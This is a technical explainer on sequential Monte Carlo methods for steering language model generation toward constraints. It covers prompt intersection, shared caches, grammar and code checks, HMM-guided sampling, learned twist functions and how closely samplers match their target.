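Prompt intersection is the task of writing a completion that is likely after each of several prompts. The target is proportional to the product of the completion's probabilities under the prompts. In outline, the program for two prompts is:

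```
def step(self):
    token = self.sample(self.transformer(self.prompt_1 + self.s))
    self.observe(self.transformer(self.prompt_2 + self.s), token)
    if token == END: self.finish()
    else: self.s += token
```

Here `self.s` is the completion so far, and `self.transformer` returns the model's next-token probabilities for a given context. The second line draws a token using the first prompt. The third line multiplies the weight by the probability of that token under the second prompt. A `condition` line could add a hard rule, such as a limit on word length.

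Suppose there are three possible tokens, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after the first prompt and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 after the second. The program above picks the first token 60% of the time and then gives it a weight of 0.1. A better proposal multiplies each token's probabilities under the two prompts, which gives 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06, for a total of 0.21. It then draws the tokens with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and every draw gets the same weight of 0.21. Both versions have the same target. Lew and colleagues ran both ten times at several particle counts, and the proposal that used both prompts gave higher average estimates of log Z, which indicates a closer match to the target.

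The 0.21 is still necessary because without it, the sampler multiplies next-token probabilities and rescales them at every step, which is a soft version of masking. Chan and colleagues tested how much this matters using GPT-2 and the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 completions and scored each one with the product of the whole-string probabilities and with the product rescaled at every token. The token-level score was too high for "a great guy." because "a" is a likely next word after both prompts, and too low for "Carl Sagan." They compared both scores with GPT-2's probabilities after a prompt that asks for a physicist and author directly. The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-string score and 0.090 for the token-level score. This is one small example, and its completions all came from a search guided by the token-level score, but it shows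 that the two targets can be very different.

Chan and colleagues also combine models. Because different models usually split text into different tokens, the method converts each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte and runs SMC one byte at a time. The combination rule can be a product, an average or something in between. A product, with exponents that add up to 1, minimizes the weighted sum of KL(combination, model) over the models, and an average minimizes the weighted sum of KL(model, combination). The product therefore favors texts that are probable under every model, while the average keeps texts that are probable under only one. In their text generation experiments, products consistently beat the more usual averaging of token probabilities, and more particles sometimes improved the results further.

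### The shared cache

Particles often share long openings because resampling duplicates particles. LLaMPPL stores all the contexts it has processed in a trie, a tree in which texts with the same opening share a path until they first differ. Each node represents a token and holds the model's internal vectors for it, along with the next-token probabilities if the program has requested them. When a program requests probabilities for a context, the library follows the matching path as far as it goes and runs the model only on the remaining tokens. The stored vectors can be reused because a left-to-right model's internal vectors for a token don't depend on later tokens.

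With 16 particles, a 200-token prompt and 50 tokens already written, a program without a cache would reread 16 × 250 = 4,000 tokens to extend every particle by one token. With the cache, it processes at most 16. Lew and colleagues point out that token-by-token control is impractical through an interface that keeps no state between requests, because every token needs a new call with a longer context. In practice, this kind of program therefore needs a model that the user can run.

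### Cheap checks at every token, costly checks on each particle

A mask requires a verdict on every token in the vocabulary at every step. Parsers can do this for a grammar, but nobody can run a program 50,000 times per token to find out which next tokens would make it crash. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, divide the potentials accordingly. The cheap ones go into the mask. The costly ones run only on the text that each particle actually has. After each extension, the weight update is

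new weight = old weight × (total probability of the allowed tokens) × (costly score after the extension / costly score before it)

The middle factor corrects for the mask, and the last factor adds the information that the mask leaves out. If a line of code crashes, the score that is slow to compute falls to 0, and the next resampling step replaces that particle with a copy of another. The sampler resamples only when the effective sample size is low, for example below a third of the number of particles. In the Python task, one step is a whole line of code, because a fragment of a line usually can't run.

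They tested this on four tasks:

- **Goal inference.** The model translates a description of a goal into a formal planning language. The costly check simulates a correct plan and asks whether its final state is consistent with the goal written so far.
- **Molecules.** The model writes drug-like molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. The costly check is a validator for partial molecules, and the score is a standard measure of drug-likeness.
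- **Data science.** The model writes Python for problems in the DS-1000 benchmark. The costly check runs the finished lines on a test case and looks for errors.
- **Text-to-SQL.** The model turns a question into a database query. The costly check asks whether each column belongs to one of the tables in the query, which the grammar doesn't guarantee.

The data science task used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the other tasks used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. All the methods in the table that use weights used ten particles.

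| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask and correction | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask and costly check at the end, no correction | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, correction and costly check at the end | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| The same, with checks and resampling along the way (SMC) | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

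The data science task uses no grammar constraint because the model already writes well-formed Python, so the two methods that check only at the end are identical on this task.

Most of the gain comes from the computationally intensive checks and from applying them early. Correcting the distortion caused by masking adds about 0.04 on SQL, and about the same on molecules when the intensive check is left out, but it makes no significant difference on goal inference. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort code and other formal languages less than ordinary prose. On SQL, SMC does almost no better than importance sampling.

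On three of the four tasks, SMC matched or beat importance sampling with a tenth as many particles. It also let the smaller models beat models more than eight times larger on three tasks. The added time was rarely more than about 30 milliseconds per token, partly because many checks run on the CPU and only at the end of a line or clause.

Some of these checks require information that a user may not have. The goal inference check needs a correct plan, and the data science check runs on a test case that comes with the problem, though it detects only crashes, not wrong answers. The scores therefore show how SMC performs when the user already has a good check.

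The weights are also somewhat informative about which answers are right. Loula and colleagues grouped equivalent outputs and compared each group's total weight with the scores. For SMC, the correlation was about 0.8 in three tasks and 0.37 in data science.

### Letting a model write the program

*Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the potentials and decide how far each particle should go between checks. Its system, DisCIPL, has a Planner, GPT-4o, and a Follower, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The Planner reads the task and writes a LLaMPPL program, and the Follower generates the text by running it. If the program crashes, the Planner receives the error message and tries again.

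The Planner's instructions describe several techniques. The program can give the Follower two prompts, one that describes the constraints and is used to propose words, and a more general one used to score the result for fluency. It can also add notes to the Follower's context, such as how much of a budget is left, and check the finished text.

The tests used COLLIE, a benchmark of constraints such as placing given words at given positions in a sentence. They also used a small set of puzzles that Grand and colleagues wrote, including poems with a fixed structure and shopping lists within a budget. The sampling methods used 32 particles or drafts. The first three columns of the table below give the expected share of valid answers. The last column gives a judge model's coherence rating out of 10 for the COLLIE sentences.

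| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles | Coherence (sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower with SMC | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 5.71 |
| Follower with importance sampling | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 5.30 |
| Follower with rejection sampling | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 8.61 |
| Follower alone | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 9.00 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 9.08 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 7.66 |

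The programs let a very small model satisfy sentence constraints that GPT-4o usually failed, but the sentences became much less coherent. SMC produced more coherent sentences than importance sampling, probably because resampling removes particles that satisfy a constraint awkwardly. The comparison models date from 2024, so the table is weak evidence of how the method would compare with current models.

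On a task that requires certain words, validity fell when the number of particles rose above eight. The fluency prompt doesn't mention the required words, so they get low probabilities. A particle that has just used one therefore has a lower weight than a particle that has put it off, and resampling after every word removes the particles that are making progress. The weights reflect the required words a particle has already used, but not the ones it still has to use. Extending each particle to the next required word before resampling would avoid the problem, because the particles being compared would all have used the same number of required words. The Planner tended to write word-by-word steps, even when its prompt included an expert program that did otherwise.

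### Grammar targets for language learners

*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a tutor that has to use a particular construction in conversation, such as "enjoy" followed by an -ing verb. The target constructions come from the English Grammar Profile, which lists 1,222 skills by proficiency level. The paper uses GenLM Control, a library from the same line of work as LLaMPPL.

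Each potential in this library has two parts. The `complete` function runs once, on the finished text, and checks whether it satisfies the constraint. For "enjoy", it parses the sentence and checks that an -ing verb depends on that word. The `prefix` function runs at every step and returns a heuristic score that takes little compute, such as a penalty that shrinks once "enjoy" appears. A crude heuristic can waste particles, but it doesn't change the final target.

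On five hand-coded skills, a Qwen 2 model with 0.5 billion parameters produced the target construction 58% of the time with one particle and 98% with eight. In the earlier study that set this task, the best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that could retry, reached 96.3%. When McCurdy and colleagues also restricted the small model to about 3,400 elementary word forms, it reached 85% with four particles and 94% with eight.

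These figures don't show how much the early hints contribute. If every draft had an independent 58% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed 99.9% of the time, and the final check alone could find it. But success rates vary by prompt, and an average can combine easy prompts with ones where the model almost never succeeds. In Grand and colleagues' sentence tasks, the Follower alone succeeded 4% of the time. The same calculation predicts at least one valid sentence among 32 drafts about 73% of the time, but rejection sampling succeeded only 11% of the time. Early guidance matters most for prompts where complete drafts almost always fail.

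In a harder test, Llama 3.1 8B had to use up to six of 29 constructions in one reply. GPT-5.4 wrote the potentials, and the researchers repaired some of them, eight by hand. Average success rose from 49% with one particle to 72% with eight and 78% with 32. An earlier method, which guides generation with a classifier trained for each construction, got 69%. Ratings of the replies' quality barely changed as the number of particles rose.

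GPT-5.4 then wrote usable potentials for 1,218 of the 1,222 skills. With these potentials and 16 particles, the Llama model succeeded on 89% of skills at the lowest proficiency level and 75% at the highest. Asking GPT-5.4 directly for the sentences worked 95% and 96% of the time. SMC has the advantage that GPT-5.4 writes each potential only once, and a small model on the learner's device can then reuse it. With 32 particles, most configurations produced more than 100 words per minute, but the Llama 8B model produced only 60, which is slower than a typical learner reads.

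In these experiments, McCurdy and colleagues always return the particle with the highest weight instead of drawing one in proportion to weight. This is reasonable for a tutor that needs one good sentence, but the outputs don't follow the target distribution.

### Computing the future with a hidden Markov model

For some constraints, a sampler can estimate the chance of success after each possible next token without running any particles. This requires two simplifications. The first is that the constraint can be checked by a finite automaton, a machine that reads the text one token at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. Regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers use, describe constraints of this kind.

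The second simplification replaces the language model, for this calculation only, with a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM moves at random between a fixed set of hidden states and emits one token from each. Because both machines have finitely many states, dynamic programming can work backward from the end of the text and compute the probability that a random continuation satisfies the constraint, for every pair of automaton state and hidden state. The sampler then uses

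next-token probability ∝ p0(token, given the text so far) × HMM's probability of satisfying the constraint after that token

In the A/B example, a perfect HMM would supply the 1% and the 50%, and the first draw would already have the right proportions.

Ctrl-G, a 2024 system, does the HMM calculation exactly for deterministic automata, in which each token leads to only one next state. Nondeterministic automata allow several next states and can be far smaller. For example, checking whether the 20th token from the end is a certain keyword takes around 20 states with a nondeterministic automaton and around 2^20, or a million, with a deterministic one. But the dynamic program can count a text more than once if the automaton can accept it by several paths. Counting each text only once is #P-complete, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist.

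Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, use a randomized approximation instead. Working backward, their algorithm keeps a sample of valid endings for each pair of states. An ending that can be reached by several paths counts only along the first path in a fixed order, so it is counted once. The running time grows polynomially with the length of the text and the sizes of the NFA and the HMM. With a chosen probability, every estimate along a text is within a chosen relative error ε of the HMM's exact value.

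Over a text of n tokens, they prove that the output distribution differs from exact HMM-guided generation by at most n × ε in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Their experiments set ε to 0.1 and allowed 64 tokens, which makes the bound 6.4. Total variation distance can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at that setting. The measured errors were much smaller, with a worst relative error of about 0.003 among the 232 test cases where a brute-force calculation finished in time.

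The tests asked for sentences that use given words and also satisfy an awkward rule, such as a word that must appear on both sides of a separator. Each of the 500 cases had a limit of 256 seconds, and a judge model rated the successful outputs from 1 to 4. These are the results for Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model:

| Method | Successful cases | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 45% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
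| XGrammar (masking) | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| Sun and Meel's method | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

The quality scores for prompting and Ctrl-G cover only the cases where they succeeded, and Ctrl-G timed out or ran out of memory mostly on the larger constraints. The low score for masking reflects the distortion described at the start of this section. For one set of words, XGrammar's output was a good sentence followed by dozens of repetitions of "end" before it satisfied the rule near the length limit. Sun and Meel didn't include a particle method in this comparison.

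The main assumption is that the HMM predicts how the language model would continue. Sun and Meel train a 128-state HMM on samples from the language model, and their guarantees don't cover the difference between the two models. With 128 states, the HMM can track whether a keyword is likely to come up soon, but it can't represent the steps of an argument or determine whether a program will run. The constraint must also be one that a finite automaton can check. For context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as matching brackets, the best known algorithm with a similar guarantee runs in time that grows with the 57th power of the text's length.

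SMC could remove the first assumption by treating the HMM as a proposal. If h(text) is the HMM's probability that the text will end up satisfying the constraint, each particle's incremental weight would be

(sum over next tokens of p0(token, given the text) × h(text with the token)) / h(text)

If the HMM predicted the language model perfectly, this ratio would always be 1 and the particles would never need resampling. The weights correct for errors in the HMM's predictions.

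## Twist functions: learned estimates of future reward

A hidden Markov model can estimate future reward only for constraints that a finite automaton can check. No automaton can check whether a review will sound like a one-star review or whether a reply will score well with a reward model. For potentials like these, Zhao and colleagues train a neural network that takes a partial text and estimates the potential its completions will receive. This estimate is called a twist function, a term from the particle filter literature.

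### The optimal twist

The optimal twist ψ* of a partial text s is the average potential of its completions under the base model:

ψ*(s) = sum over completions c of p0(c | s) × φ(s followed by c)

For a complete text, ψ* is the potential itself, and for the empty text it is Z. The twist of any other text is an average of the twists one token later:

ψ*(s) = sum over next tokens v of p0(v | s) × ψ*(s followed by v)

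In the two-token example, the twists are the average future potentials from the first section, 1 for x and 5 for y. Averaging them over the first token gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, which is Z.

A sampler that knew ψ* could draw each token with probability

q(v | s) = p0(v | s) × ψ*(s followed by v) / ψ*(s)

The recursion guarantees that these probabilities sum to 1. When they are multiplied over a whole text, each intermediate twist appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the twists cancel and leave the target, p0(s) × φ(s) / Z. In the example, the sampler starts with y 55.6% of the time and then picks 1 with probability 0.75 × 4 / 5 = 60%. The product is 33.3%, the target probability of y1.

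Every draft from this sampler has the same importance weight, p0(s) × φ(s) / q(s) = 1.8, so a single draft is an exact sample and its weight is exactly Z. Zhao and colleagues prove that this happens only if both the intermediate targets and the proposal match the target distribution. In the earlier comparison, the four-particle sampler with perfect intermediate targets but a base-model proposal met only the first condition, so it was barely better than importance sampling.

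For partial sequences of the same length, only the ratios between their twists matter. Twists of 2 and 10 for x and y give the same proposal as twists of 1 and 5. Doubling both twists doubles the first weight and halves the second, so the estimate of Z stays the same.

### The twist-induced proposal

Nobody can compute ψ* for a real language model, so the sampler uses a trained approximation ψ. The intermediate target for a partial text becomes p0(s) × ψ(s), and the sampler draws the next token from the twist-induced proposal:

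q(v | s) = p0(v | s) × ψ(s followed by v) / (sum over tokens u of p0(u | s) × ψ(s followed by u))

The network produces a value for every token in the vocabulary in one pass, just as the language model produces a probability for every token, so the sum takes little extra computation.

This proposal minimizes the variance of the one-step weights. For a given partial text s, the weight of token v is p0(v | s) × ψ(s followed by v) / (q(v | s) × ψ(s)). Its average over tokens drawn from q is the same whatever q is, because q cancels. The best possible q would make the weight equal to that average for every token, and the twist-induced proposal does exactly this. The weight is then

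(sum over tokens u of p0(u | s) × ψ(s followed by u)) / ψ(s)

and depends only on the text before the new token. The sampler can therefore resample before it draws the token, so that copies of a particle get separate draws.

The result covers one step at a time. If the sampler resamples only every few tokens, the best proposal would weight each block of tokens by the twist at its end, and normalizing it would require a sum over all possible blocks. The one-step and block proposals are the same when the twist is perfect but can differ when it is not.

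Zhao and colleagues tested the twist-induced proposal on the toxic children's stories that rejection sampling takes a long time to find. Importance sampling from the base model generally found none. SMC with learned twists and the base model as proposal came close to exact samples given enough particles, and the twist-induced proposal did so with orders of magnitude fewer. With the twist-induced proposal, resampling made no visible difference, because the proposal already contained the information in the twists.

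### Why the last step needs the true reward

At the last token, the ideal proposal would need the potential φ of the finished text for every possible last token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a separate reward model, that means 50,000 reward calls per particle. Zhao and colleagues instead use a learned twist ψ to propose the last token, then call the reward model once for each finished text. The final weight includes the factor φ(s) / ψ(s), which corrects for using the twist in place of the potential.

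Suppose the network in the toy example gives y a twist of 3 instead of 5, and gives both y1 and y2 a twist of 4, although y2 has a potential of 8.

| Text | Proposal probability | Total weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.357 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| x2 | 0.214 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| y1 | 0.321 | 1.87 | 0.60 |
| y2 | 0.107 | 3.73 | 0.40 |

The last column equals the product of base probability and potential in the original table, so the weights correct both errors. A single draft starts with y 43% of the time instead of 55.6%, but the sampler still approaches the target as the number of particles grows. Each draft is worth about 0.87 of a draft from the target, compared with 0.51 for a draft from the base model.

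If the sampler used the network's estimate at the last step without the correction, it would approach a distribution in which y2 has a probability of 12.5% instead of 22.2%, and adding particles would not remove this error.

Some targets also have potentials that apply before the end of the sequence, such as a rule about word length. Zhao and colleagues then split the twist into the potential at the current token and the expected potential of later tokens. If the current potential is quick to compute for every token in the vocabulary, as with a mask, the sampler can use its exact value and the network learns only the future part. If it is slow, the network can estimate both parts for the proposal, and the sampler computes the exact potential only for the tokens it draws.

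### Four ways to learn a twist

The learning rules below all have the optimal twist as their solution, up to a constant. They differ mainly in which texts they need for training.

**FUDGE**, a method that Yang and Klein published in 2021, treats the twist as a prediction of success. It takes a partial text, finishes it with the base model, and trains the network to predict the potential of the result, using the loss for a yes/no classifier:

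loss = −φ × log ψ(s) − (1 − φ) × log(1 − ψ(s))

The prediction that minimizes the average loss is the average potential. The potential must lie between 0 and 1, so in the toy example all potentials are divided by 8. The network then learns 0.125 for x and 0.625 for y, which have the correct 1 to 5 ratio. The partial texts can come from anywhere, but the completions must come from the base model, because the twist is an average over that model's completions. If success is rare, almost every completion trains the network to predict zero.

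**Soft Q-learning** uses the recursion. For each partial text, it compares the network's twist with the average of its twists one token later:

loss = (log(sum over v of p0(v | s) × ψ(s followed by v)) − log ψ(s))²

Training holds the first term fixed and adjusts the second. For complete texts, the loss is (log φ(s) − log ψ(s))². Zhao and colleagues show that the loss for partial texts is the squared logarithm of the one-step weight under the twist-induced proposal. Minimizing this loss therefore pushes every weight toward 1.

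This rule can learn from texts from any source, since the recursion must hold for all of them. It doesn't need samples from the target or completions of each partial text. But the reward enters only at complete texts, and the rule trains each earlier twist on later ones, so errors spread backward. If the network gives y2 a twist of 4 instead of 8, the rule pulls the twist of y toward 4 instead of 5. The rule also uses the logarithm of φ, which is undefined when a text fails a yes/no constraint and φ is zero, so it needs a potential that is always positive.

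**SIXO**, which Lawson and colleagues published in 2022, trains a classifier to distinguish partial texts sampled from the target from those sampled from the base model. With equal numbers of each, the best classifier's odds that a text came from the target are target(s) / p0(s), which equals ψ*(s) / Z. In the example, y makes up 55.6% of the target's first tokens and 20% of the base model's, so its odds are 2.78. The odds for x are 0.556, so the ratio of y's odds to x's is again 5. Base-model samples are easy to get, but the classifier also needs target samples, which the twist is meant to help produce.

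### Contrastive twist learning

At each length, a twist function ψ defines a distribution over partial texts s, proportional to p0(s) × ψ(s). Zhao and colleagues' own rule, contrastive twist learning, minimizes the forward KL divergence from the target's distribution over partial texts to this one, summed over all lengths.

The logarithm of the twisted distribution is log p0(s) + log ψ(s) − log(normalizer). Training doesn't change p0, so that term drops out of the gradient. The gradient of the log normalizer is the average of the gradient of log ψ over the twisted distribution itself. This leaves the update direction

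(average of ∇ log ψ(s) over partial texts from the target) − (average of ∇ log ψ(s) over partial texts from p0 × ψ)

The first average raises the twist on positive samples, which are drawn from the target. The second lowers it on negative samples, which are drawn from the current twisted distribution. If the twists of x and y are both 1 at first, the twisted distribution is the base model and starts with y 20% of the time. The update for log ψ(y) is 0.556 − 0.2 = 0.356, and for log ψ(x) it is −0.356. The update for log ψ(y) shrinks to 0.127 when ψ(y) is three times ψ(x), and to zero when it is five times ψ(x).

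Rejection sampling gives exact positive samples if the largest possible potential is known and samples are accepted often enough. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues run importance sampling or SMC with the current twists and weight the finished texts by their true potentials. Each finished text provides a positive sample at every length, because truncating an exact sample from the target gives an exact sample from the target's distribution over partial texts.

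The same drafts can often serve as negative samples, weighted by the network's twists instead. Suppose the four drafts are again x1, x1, x2 and y1, and both twists are 1. The share of y1 is 4/7 in the positive average, which uses the true potentials, and 1/4 in the negative average, which uses the twists. The update for log ψ(y) is 4/7 − 1/4 ≈ 0.321, close to the exact value of 0.356.

If all four drafts start with x, which happens 41% of the time, the update is zero and the network learns nothing about y. This is a serious problem for rare targets, because almost every batch of base-model drafts contains no positive sample. The method works when each improvement in the twist makes successes more common in the next batch, but it needs some successes to start. A graded potential helps because it distinguishes between failures. Zhao and colleagues note that the classifier's probability of toxicity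 gives a smoother learning signal than a threshold.

Like the contrastive rule, SIXO's gradient raises the twist on samples from the target and lowers it on negative samples. SIXO draws its negative samples from the base model, so they are exact, whereas the contrastive rule has to approximate them. SIXO also scales each term of the gradient by how badly its classifier does on that text.

| Rule | Texts needed for training | Restriction on the potential | Solution in the toy case (x, y) |
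|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Partial texts from any source, completed by the base model | Between 0 and 1 | 0.125, 0.625 |
| Soft Q | Any texts | Above 0 | 1, 5 |
| SIXO | Samples from the target and the base model | None | 0.556, 2.78 |
| Contrastive | Samples from the target and from p0 × ψ | None | Any pair in the ratio 1 to 5 |

### Why forward KL

Zhao and colleagues chose forward KL because it penalizes a twist that is too low on texts the target produces often. This error is hard to undo in SMC because resampling will probably delete an early partial text whose twist is far too low, and later steps can only extend the particles that remain. A twist that is too high wastes particles on a bad opening, but later weights can still remove them. Zhao and colleagues hope that errors in early steps behave this way, but don't prove it.

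Forward KL penalizes a twist for missing a kind of text only if the positive samples include that kind. When the samples come from the same imperfect sampler, any kind of text it never produces has no effect on the loss. Exact samples avoid this problem, and how well each rule does in practice depends partly on whether they are available.

### Twists as soft value functions

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. The twist is a value function in two senses. If the potential φ is the reward, ψ* is the ordinary value of the base model as a policy, since it is the average reward when the base model finishes the text. If r is the reward and φ = exp(β × r), the logarithm of the twist divided by β is a soft value:

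V(s) = (1/β) × log ψ*(s)

This is the highest score that any distribution over completions of the text can achieve, where the score is the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the base model's distribution. For the empty text it equals (log Z)/β, the maximum of the objective J that KL-penalized RL optimizes.

In the toy example with β = 1, V(y) = log 5 = 1.61. The base model's average reward after y is lower, 1.56, because a soft value gives extra weight to the better completions. The soft value rises to 1.72 at β = 3 and approaches 2.08, the reward of y2, as β grows. An ordinary average of rewards is therefore the wrong estimate for the weights, especially when the reward strength β is high.

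The recursion for the twist becomes the soft Bellman equation from RL. The twist-induced proposal is the policy implied by the soft values, so the twist corresponds to the critic and the proposal to the actor in actor-critic RL. When an RL method trains a policy, the policy's errors carry over to its outputs, whereas SMC uses the twist to choose and weight particles and then corrects the result with the true potential.

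### One network for many conditions

A twist trained for one-star reviews does not work for two-star reviews. A conditional twist ψ(s, o) takes the condition o as a second input, so one network can be used for many targets. The potential is then the probability of o given the finished text, and the optimal twist is the probability of o given the text so far.

The toy case illustrates this when we condition on the second token. If the second token is 2, the twists are the base model's probabilities of 2, which are 0.375 after x and 0.25 after y. The first token should then be x with probability 0.8 × 0.375 / (0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.25) ≈ 86%. If the second token is 1, the twists are 0.625 and 0.75, and the probability of x is about 77%.

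Conditional twist functions can be trained on exact positive samples generated by the base model. Zhao and colleagues train a network for infilling, where the model writes 15 tokens that lead into a given 10-token ending. They generate 25 tokens with the base model and treat the last ten as the given ending. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the target for that ending, obtained without search or a reward model. For SIXO, pairing each opening with the ending of another text in the batch gives exact negative samples.

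The same trick works with a classifier. If we draw a review from the base model and then draw a star rating from the classifier's probabilities for that review, the review is an exact sample conditioned on that rating. But the user doesn't choose the rating, so rare conditions are also rare in the training data. If 5% of the ratings are one star, only 5% of the training pairs are about one-star reviews.

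### Why greedy decoding misses the target

Zhao and colleagues point out that greedy decoding, which keeps whichever continuation a network scores highest, doesn't sample from the target even if the twists are optimal. One version of controlled decoding, a 2023 method by Mudgal and colleagues, similarly draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest score from a learned "prefix scorer".

In the toy case, always picking the token with the highest twist produces y2 every time, although y2 has a probability of only 22% under the target. Multiplying the twist by the base probability before taking the maximum produces y1 every time, which is the most likely text under the target but only one of the four.

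Picking the best of K draws from the base model lies between these extremes. The chosen draw starts with y 20% of the time for K = 1, 59% for K = 4 and 97% for K = 16. The 59% at K = 4 is close to the correct 55.6% by coincidence. Sampling one of the K candidates in proportion to its twist would instead bring this frequency closer to 55.6% as K grows.

### Learning twists for diffusion models

Two 2026 papers train twists for diffusion models, which start from noise and refine the whole output over many steps. The usual kind for text is a masked diffusion model, which starts with every position hidden and reveals tokens in no fixed order, so a partial text has gaps instead of a missing end. The optimal twist is still the average potential of completions sampled from the base model.

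Without training, the twist takes more computation to estimate in this setting. For images, a standard formula quickly estimates the finished picture from a noisy one, and the reward model can score that estimate. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* that discrete text has no equivalent. The usual substitute is to complete each particle M times at every step and average the exponentiated rewards, which requires M reward calls per particle per step. The paper's method instead trains a small extra output layer on the diffusion model, which adds at most about 5% to the time of a forward pass.

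Their training rule has the same contrastive gradient as Zhao and colleagues', but diffusion lets them reuse each positive sample more often. Hiding random tokens in a finished sample from the target gives a valid positive sample for an earlier step. A ten-token text has only one five-token opening, but 252 versions with five tokens hidden. One compute-intensive reward evaluation can therefore support many training updates.

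The twist-induced proposal is harder to use with diffusion models. One diffusion step can change many positions at once, and normalizing the proposal would require computing the twist for every possible next state. Kim and colleagues therefore use the twist only in the weights, and use the base model or a fine-tuned model as the proposal.

At equal generation time, their method generally beat the alternatives on toxic text, DNA sequences, protein design and an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, though SMC with M = 4 did about as well on the DNA reward used for training. In the toxic-text task, the contrastive rule learned faster than a regression on the average exponentiated reward, which trains on texts from the base model, few of which have high reward. Kim and colleagues list sparse or noisy rewards as a weakness, because the first positive samples still come from SMC with averaged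 completions. Training is worthwhile mainly when computing the reward takes a lot of compute and users need many samples.

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses instability early in training, when a few drafts can have nearly all the weight. Each round looks for the distribution closest to the target within a fixed KL distance of the current sampler, which it does by raising the importance weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, weights of 1, 1, 1 and 4 become 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the heaviest draft's share falls from 57% to 40%. The network then fits the reweighted drafts by maximum likelihood, and the next round starts from the improved sampler. In this method, the twist adds a learned bias to the model's predictions, so it changes the proposal as well as the weights.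 Wang and colleagues report higher rewards on text and images than other methods that leave the base model unchanged, at the same generation budget, with some trade-off between quality and diversity.

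## Measuring how closely samples match the target

A higher average reward doesn't mean a sampler is closer to the target. Papers on controlled generation often report average reward anyway, sometimes with a diversity score. A common one is the average distance between the outputs' embeddings, which are vectors that a network computes so that similar texts get nearby vectors.

Both measures can be close to the target's values even when a sampler misses much of the target. In the two-token example, suppose a sampler returns x1 a third of the time and y1 otherwise. With the logarithm of the potential as the reward, its average reward is 0.92, exactly the same as the target's. But it never produces x2 or y2, which make up 39% of the target. If embedding distance mostly reflects the first token, the sampler's diversity is also close to the target's, since two of its outputs start with different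 tokens 44% of the time, compared with 49% for the target. A higher diversity score isn't necessarily better, because a sampler can raise it by producing texts that are very unlikely under the target.

### Why both KL directions need log Z

The two KL divergences do measure closeness to the target. For a sampler q they are

KL(q, target) = average over q of log(q(s) / (p0(s) × φ(s))) + log Z

KL(target, q) = average over the target of log(p0(s) × φ(s) / q(s)) − log Z

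For the base model in the toy case, the two averages are −0.31 and 0.92. Since log Z is 0.59, the reverse KL is 0.28 and the forward KL is 0.34. Without log Z, we couldn't tell whether −0.31 means a good match or a poor one.

Adding the forward and reverse KL divergences cancels log Z, but the sum doesn't distinguish a sampler that drops modes from one that produces bad text. Ranking samplers by just one of the divergences doesn't require log Z either. If an estimate of log Z is 0.1 too high, every reverse KL is 0.1 too high and every forward KL is 0.1 too low, so neither ranking changes.

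The forward KL also requires samples from the target, and both formulas require q's probability for each text. An ordinary model computes this probability in one forward pass. For SMC, computing it would require summing over every possible set of particles, so SMC needs a different approach.

### The lower bound from an ordinary run

An SMC run gives an unbiased estimate Ẑ of the partition function Z. Because the logarithm curves downward, log Ẑ is at most log Z on average. In the toy case with one draft from the base model, Ẑ is 1, 4 or 8 with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Its average is Z = 1.8, but the average of log Ẑ is about 0.31, while log Z is about 0.59.

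An ordinary run can look perfect even when its samples miss a mode. The sampler from the first section starts with x only once in 1,000 drafts, so if we run importance sampling with ten drafts, no draft starts with x in 99% of runs. In those runs, all ten weights are equal, the effective sample size is ten, and log Ẑ is about 0, even though the average of log Ẑ over all runs is 0.04.

### The upper bound from a run with one exact sample

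Zhao and colleagues get an upper bound by adding one exact sample from the target to the run. They adapt bidirectional Monte Carlo, which Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams published in 2015.

Without resampling, the procedure puts the exact sample in a random one of the N places and fills the others with drafts from q. The probability of getting a particular set of texts s1, …, sN is then

(1/N) × (sum over i of target(si) × product over j ≠ i of q(sj)) = (product over j of q(sj)) × Ẑ / Z

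This holds because target(si) / q(si) is the importance weight of si divided by Z, and Ẑ is the average weight. These "seeded" runs therefore produce each set of texts with its ordinary probability multiplied by Ẑ/Z, so sets with a high Ẑ come up more often than in ordinary runs.

The logarithm of Ẑ/Z is thus the log ratio between the probabilities of a run under the two procedures, and its average is a KL divergence:

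average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs = log Z − KL(ordinary runs, seeded runs)

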